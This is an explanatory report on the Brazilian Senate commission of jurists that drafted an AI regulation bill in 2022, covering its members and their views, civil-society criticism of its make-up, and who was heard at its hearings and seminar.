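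By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The Chamber was still discussing the bill on 1 October, with 37 other bills attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 27 November, Prado's *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (2026) still referred to a rapporteur of the AI regulation, which suggests that the deputies had not yet voted.

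Motta's condition makes practical sense, because the senators will have the last word on any changes the deputies make.

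## The chair, the rapporteur and the other sixteen members

Pacheco appointed all eighteen members of the commission and chose one to chair it and another to write its report. Outsiders could advise, but only members could vote on the draft.

### Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva

Cueva had been a judge for almost eleven years when he took the chair. He joined the STJ from the bar in June 2011, according to the court's table of its judges. He had studied law at the University of São Paulo and tax law at Harvard, then written a doctorate on environmental taxation in Frankfurt. In a speech welcoming him to the court, which the STJ published, a colleague said he had also been an attorney for the state of São Paulo and the federal treasury, served on CADE, Brazil's competition authority, and taught business law.

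His career had dealt more with taxes and markets than with computers, and his closest link to AI was data protection. In 2020 he, Mendes and Danilo Doneda, another future member, edited a book on putting the LGPD into practice, *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados: a caminho da efetividade*.

On 30 March 2022 he began with what he thought was more or less settled. The Senado Federal transcript shows that he saw a relative consensus on five principles:

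- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

These are essentially the OECD's principles, which Brazil's federal government had endorsed in May 2019, according to García and Venturini's *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (2024). Agreement on them did not settle what the law should require. Cueva said that the commission faced hard choices about how far the law should rest on principles. He thought it risky to answer questions that nobody had yet asked about a new technology.

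That worry is a reason for a general law, but he also thought the European Union's risk-based model was relevant. He mentioned biometric identification as one use that might need stricter rules. He didn't say which approach he preferred.

Four weeks later, he opened the first public hearing with three basic questions, recorded in Senado Federal's *Reunião 28/04/2022* (2022). He asked whether the law needed to define AI and, if so, how; whether it should regulate the technology from its design onwards or the risks that automated decisions create for individuals; and what legislators could usefully do while the technology was still far from mature.

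The finished draft includes both principles and detailed rules. Article 3 lists twelve principles, starting with inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, and later chapters set out the rules.

### Laura Schertel Mendes

Oliveira's *Commission of jurists responsible for creating the Artificial Intelligence regulation project* lists Mendes as a professor at IDP, and García and Venturini also list her at the University of Brasília. Her 2014 book, *Privacidade, proteção de dados e defesa do consumidor*, treated data protection as a new fundamental right. Congress wrote that right into the Constitution in February 2022, a week before Pacheco created the commission.

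Her opening speech dealt mostly with how AI systems can harm individuals. Her examples were a wrong diagnosis based on bad statistics, a recruitment program that learns from biased records, and a person who loses their freedom because facial recognition misidentified them. She believed that regulation could reduce these risks and also give investors legal certainty.

She made a more hopeful argument, citing the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that with the right rules people can design AI systems to identify discrimination, which she said is impossible when humans decide. "Impossible" is too strong, since courts do find that people have discriminated. But an auditor can run a program twice on the same job application, changing only the applicant's sex, and cannot repeat that test with a manager who has already read the application.

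Mendes proposed six premises for the law:

- respect for the Constitution, human dignity and the democratic rule of law
- a plurality and diversity of views
- dialogue between law and technology
- rules that favour sustainable growth and innovation
- consistency with existing law
- international dialogue and rules that work across borders

Few people would object to any of these. Consistency with existing law had the clearest practical consequence, because Valentim's bill had ignored the LGPD.

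When Pacheco filed the draft as a bill in 2023, Mendes told IDP that AI regulation had to consider risk and "at the same time establish a model that guarantees rights". The commission's draft gave the people affected by AI several rights, much as the LGPD does, whereas the European draft that Cueva had cited placed duties on companies but gave those people almost no rights.

### Eighteen names

The official list in the Senado Federal rules gives a job only for Cueva. In his message to the first meeting, Pacheco said the members came from academia, legal practice and public service. The table groups them by the public posts they held and by how Cueva greeted them that day.

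| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Public service | Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva (STJ), Miriam Wimmer (data protection authority), Victor Marcel Pinheiro (Senate staff) |
| Greeted as "professor" | Laura Schertel Mendes, Ana Frazão, Bruno Bioni, Danilo Doneda, Fabrício da Mota Alves, Claudia Lima Marques, Juliano Maranhão, Thiago Sombra, Georges Abboud, Estela Aranha, Clara Iglesias Keller |
| Greeted as "doctor", a common courtesy title for lawyers in Brazil | Wederson Advincula Siqueira, Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, Mariana Valente, Filipe Medon |

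The groups overlap. Cueva also called Wimmer a professor, and Pinheiro introduced himself as a public servant, a lawyer and an academic. Bioni was a director of Data Privacy Brasil's research association. Seven of the eighteen members were women.

### Agreement on ends

Each member had about three minutes to speak on 30 March. Siqueira was absent when Cueva called on him, and the others spoke politely and mostly in general terms. Frazão said that the members probably agreed on the principles and aims but not on how to achieve them. She thought regulating AI meant managing a series of trade-offs.

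The other speeches support her view. Nobody opposed regulation, and nearly everybody wanted to encourage innovation and protect rights, but their concerns differed. Maranhão pointed out that the push to regulate a technology usually starts from its risks. He wanted the commission to give equal attention to AI's benefits in industry, health and education, encourage public and private investment, and cut bureaucracy. Sombra cited a study by the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and think tank, that found AI could add up to 7% to Brazil's GDP by 2030.

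Wimmer wanted to protect what Brazil had achieved with the LGPD, whose concepts and principles many people had worked hard to agree on. She also thought that one law would not cover the whole subject and wanted room for codes of conduct and self-regulation. Keller disagreed with her about means and was much warier of self-regulation.

Valente was the most specific. She asked what extra requirements the state should meet when it uses algorithms to make decisions about citizens, especially vulnerable ones. She also wanted the commission to discuss banning uses whose risks outweighed their benefits, and mentioned that several jurisdictions were debating bans on facial recognition in policing.

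Her third subject was copyright in the databases used to train AI. She said that developers in countries that permit data mining could use Brazilian databases, while Brazilian developers had no such permission at home. The Chamber's bill included a copyright exception for this purpose, so she was closer to the deputies on this point than most critics of their bill were.

Brazil had regulated technology well in the LGPD and in its 2014 law on internet rights, the Marco Civil. But Doneda warned that the debates on those laws had produced settled concepts and tools before Congress legislated, and that the debate on AI had not. He advised his colleagues to look for subjects on which effective rules were urgent, possible or at least plausible. Aranha suggested regulating the social changes that AI brings, because a law about a particular technology quickly goes out of date.

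### The open letter

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 digital rights groups, wrote to Pacheco, Cueva and Gomes on 23 February, six days after Pacheco created the commission. In the letter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the coalition welcomed the commission but objected that it included no Black or Indigenous jurists. It also said that Pacheco had not taken account of regional representation or of the people AI affects.

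It argued that AI can strengthen discrimination by race, gender or class, so the groups most at risk should help design the law. It also argued that AI involved more than data governance. It said lawyers alone could not judge how opaque an algorithm is or how dangerous a use might be, so the work also needed computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. This criticism was fair, since the commission's chair and rapporteur had both come to AI through data protection.

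The coalition asked Pacheco to appoint more members, with attention to gender, region, race and ethnicity. It also asked the commission to hold public hearings and set up thematic groups with specialists from other fields. One of the signatories was the research association that Bioni helped to direct.

Pacheco did not enlarge the commission. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 7ª Reunião* (2022), the agenda for 9 June, lists the same eighteen names as the rules of 30 March, and Cueva named them again in his closing speech in December.

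### Did the members have to be lawyers?

Rená, the IRIS researcher, wrote in May 2022 that the Senate's internal rules allow only people with legal training to join such a commission, and that the coalition knew this. He didn't cite an article of those rules. The commission's own rules contain no such condition, although they apply the Senate's internal rules to anything they leave out. His claim is therefore unconfirmed. A simpler explanation for the lack of engineers is that Pacheco had decided to create a commission of jurists.

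The coalition seems to have accepted that choice. It asked Pacheco for more "jurists", though ones with interdisciplinary knowledge, and wanted experts from other fields to take part in the hearings and thematic groups.

Even a rule requiring legal training would not explain why the commission had no Black or Indigenous members. Silvio Almeida, a Black legal scholar, spoke at the 12 May hearing on discrimination, and García and Venturini found that an association of Black women jurists sent a written contribution. Pacheco could have appointed Black jurists without changing the kind of commission he had created.

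### Whom the commission heard

Rená described the hearings as the commission's response to the letter. The jurists might have held hearings anyway, but the criticism seems to have had some effect on the rules they approved on 30 March. Members could suggest speakers but had to consider racial and gender diversity and the balance between sectors. Under the work plan, speakers should also come from different regions.

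The commission held twelve panels over four days in April and May. Each speaker had fifteen minutes, and a debate followed. The speakers included representatives of Google, Meta, the banking federation, consumer groups and Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation. At least seven organisations that had signed the letter had someone on a panel.

Some speakers supplied the technical knowledge that the coalition had found missing. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist from Minas Gerais, used the example of a self-driving car to show how hard it is to decide what to regulate. A law could cover the whole car, the program that interprets its camera images, the voice controls or the car's behavior in traffic. He also said that other governments were moving slowly and that Brazil's speed was worrying.

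García and Venturini, researchers at the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, later counted the participants by sector. Venturini had spoken at a hearing. Their totals are slightly higher than the number of speakers and texts because they counted people with two affiliations twice.

| Sector | Hearings | Written contributions | International seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 26 | 13 | 11 |
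| Private sector | 19 | 37 | 5 |
| Civil society | 13 | 19 | 6 |
| Government | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Individuals | – | 30 | – |

The private sector was better represented in the written contributions, which anyone could send, than in the hearings, where the commission chose the speakers. Companies and their associations sent 37 contributions, more than any other group, and 32 of these came from business associations. García and Venturini found none from a trade union, although employment was one of the main worries about AI. They suggest that businesses had more staff and money for this work, which is plausible, since a small charity would have to take someone off other tasks to write a legal opinion. They counted 103 written contributions in total, while Cueva gave the figure as 102 in his closing speech, published by the Senado Federal.

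The hearings did less to improve regional balance. García and Venturini located the institutions of fifty speakers in Brazil. Forty were in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro or Brasília, and only four were in the north or north-east: two in Recife, one in Maceió and one in Manaus. The range of disciplines was also narrower than one might expect from the number of academics, because most of them were lawyers.

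The only figure on the speakers' race comes from IRIS, which counted sixty speakers and reported that a quarter of them, about fifteen people, were Black. More than half of Brazil's population identifies as Black or mixed-race. Rená called the share of Black speakers low but a substantial advance, which is reasonable given that the commission itself had no Black members. The Senate published no breakdown by race or gender, so his count is hard to check, and he gave no figure for Indigenous speakers.

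The international seminar on 9 and 10 June had 26 speakers. One was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He joined a panel on democracy and fundamental rights with two European legal scholars and Maria Paz Canales of Derechos Digitales.

In March, Bioni had hoped that the seminar would bring in experience from the global South as well as the North. But half the speakers came from institutions in the United States and eleven from Europe. García and Venturini counted one from Latin America, one from Africa and none from Asia. Two European Commission officials spoke, so the jurists heard about the European model directly from people working on it.

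### Being heard and having a vote

Mendes summed up the hearings for her colleagues on 18 May (Senado Federal, *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). She said that speakers on all twelve panels had wanted concrete rules and procedures as well as principles. She explained that principles could guide judges but were often less useful to developers. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, of Data Privacy Brasil, had pointed out that none of the three bills set out a procedure for assessing risk.

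The draft's liability rule is the clearest sign of influence. Specialists had firmly criticised the Chamber's bill for making fault the normal basis for compensation. Dora Kaufman, who had also spoken at the Senate's debate in 2021, described a European Parliament proposal that set stricter liability for high-risk AI than for other systems. The commission's draft adopted the same division. Its members therefore took up an idea they had heard from Kaufman, though she may not have been the one who persuaded them, since they may already have known the European proposal.

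Doneda, Wimmer, Keller, Bioni and Valente coordinated the commission's five thematic groups, which dealt with concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk and impact assessment, innovation, and supervision. All five coordinators were members of the commission, so specialists from other fields led none of the groups, though the coalition had wanted such specialists to take part. Doneda died on 4 December 2022, three days after the vote on the draft, and the commission dedicated its report to him.

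According to Mendes's summary, the speakers on the risk panel agreed that the law should, or at least could, ban some uses of AI, including facial recognition for public security, but the draft's list of prohibited uses did not include this use. Ação Educativa's *A Importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), a statement by civil society groups, recalled the criticism of that omission and said that the broader range of speakers had only partly solved the problem of representation.

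That judgement is fair. The vote was unanimous, so a few more members would probably not have defeated the draft. But a member who wanted the ban could have proposed it and voted for it, which speakers at the hearings could not do.
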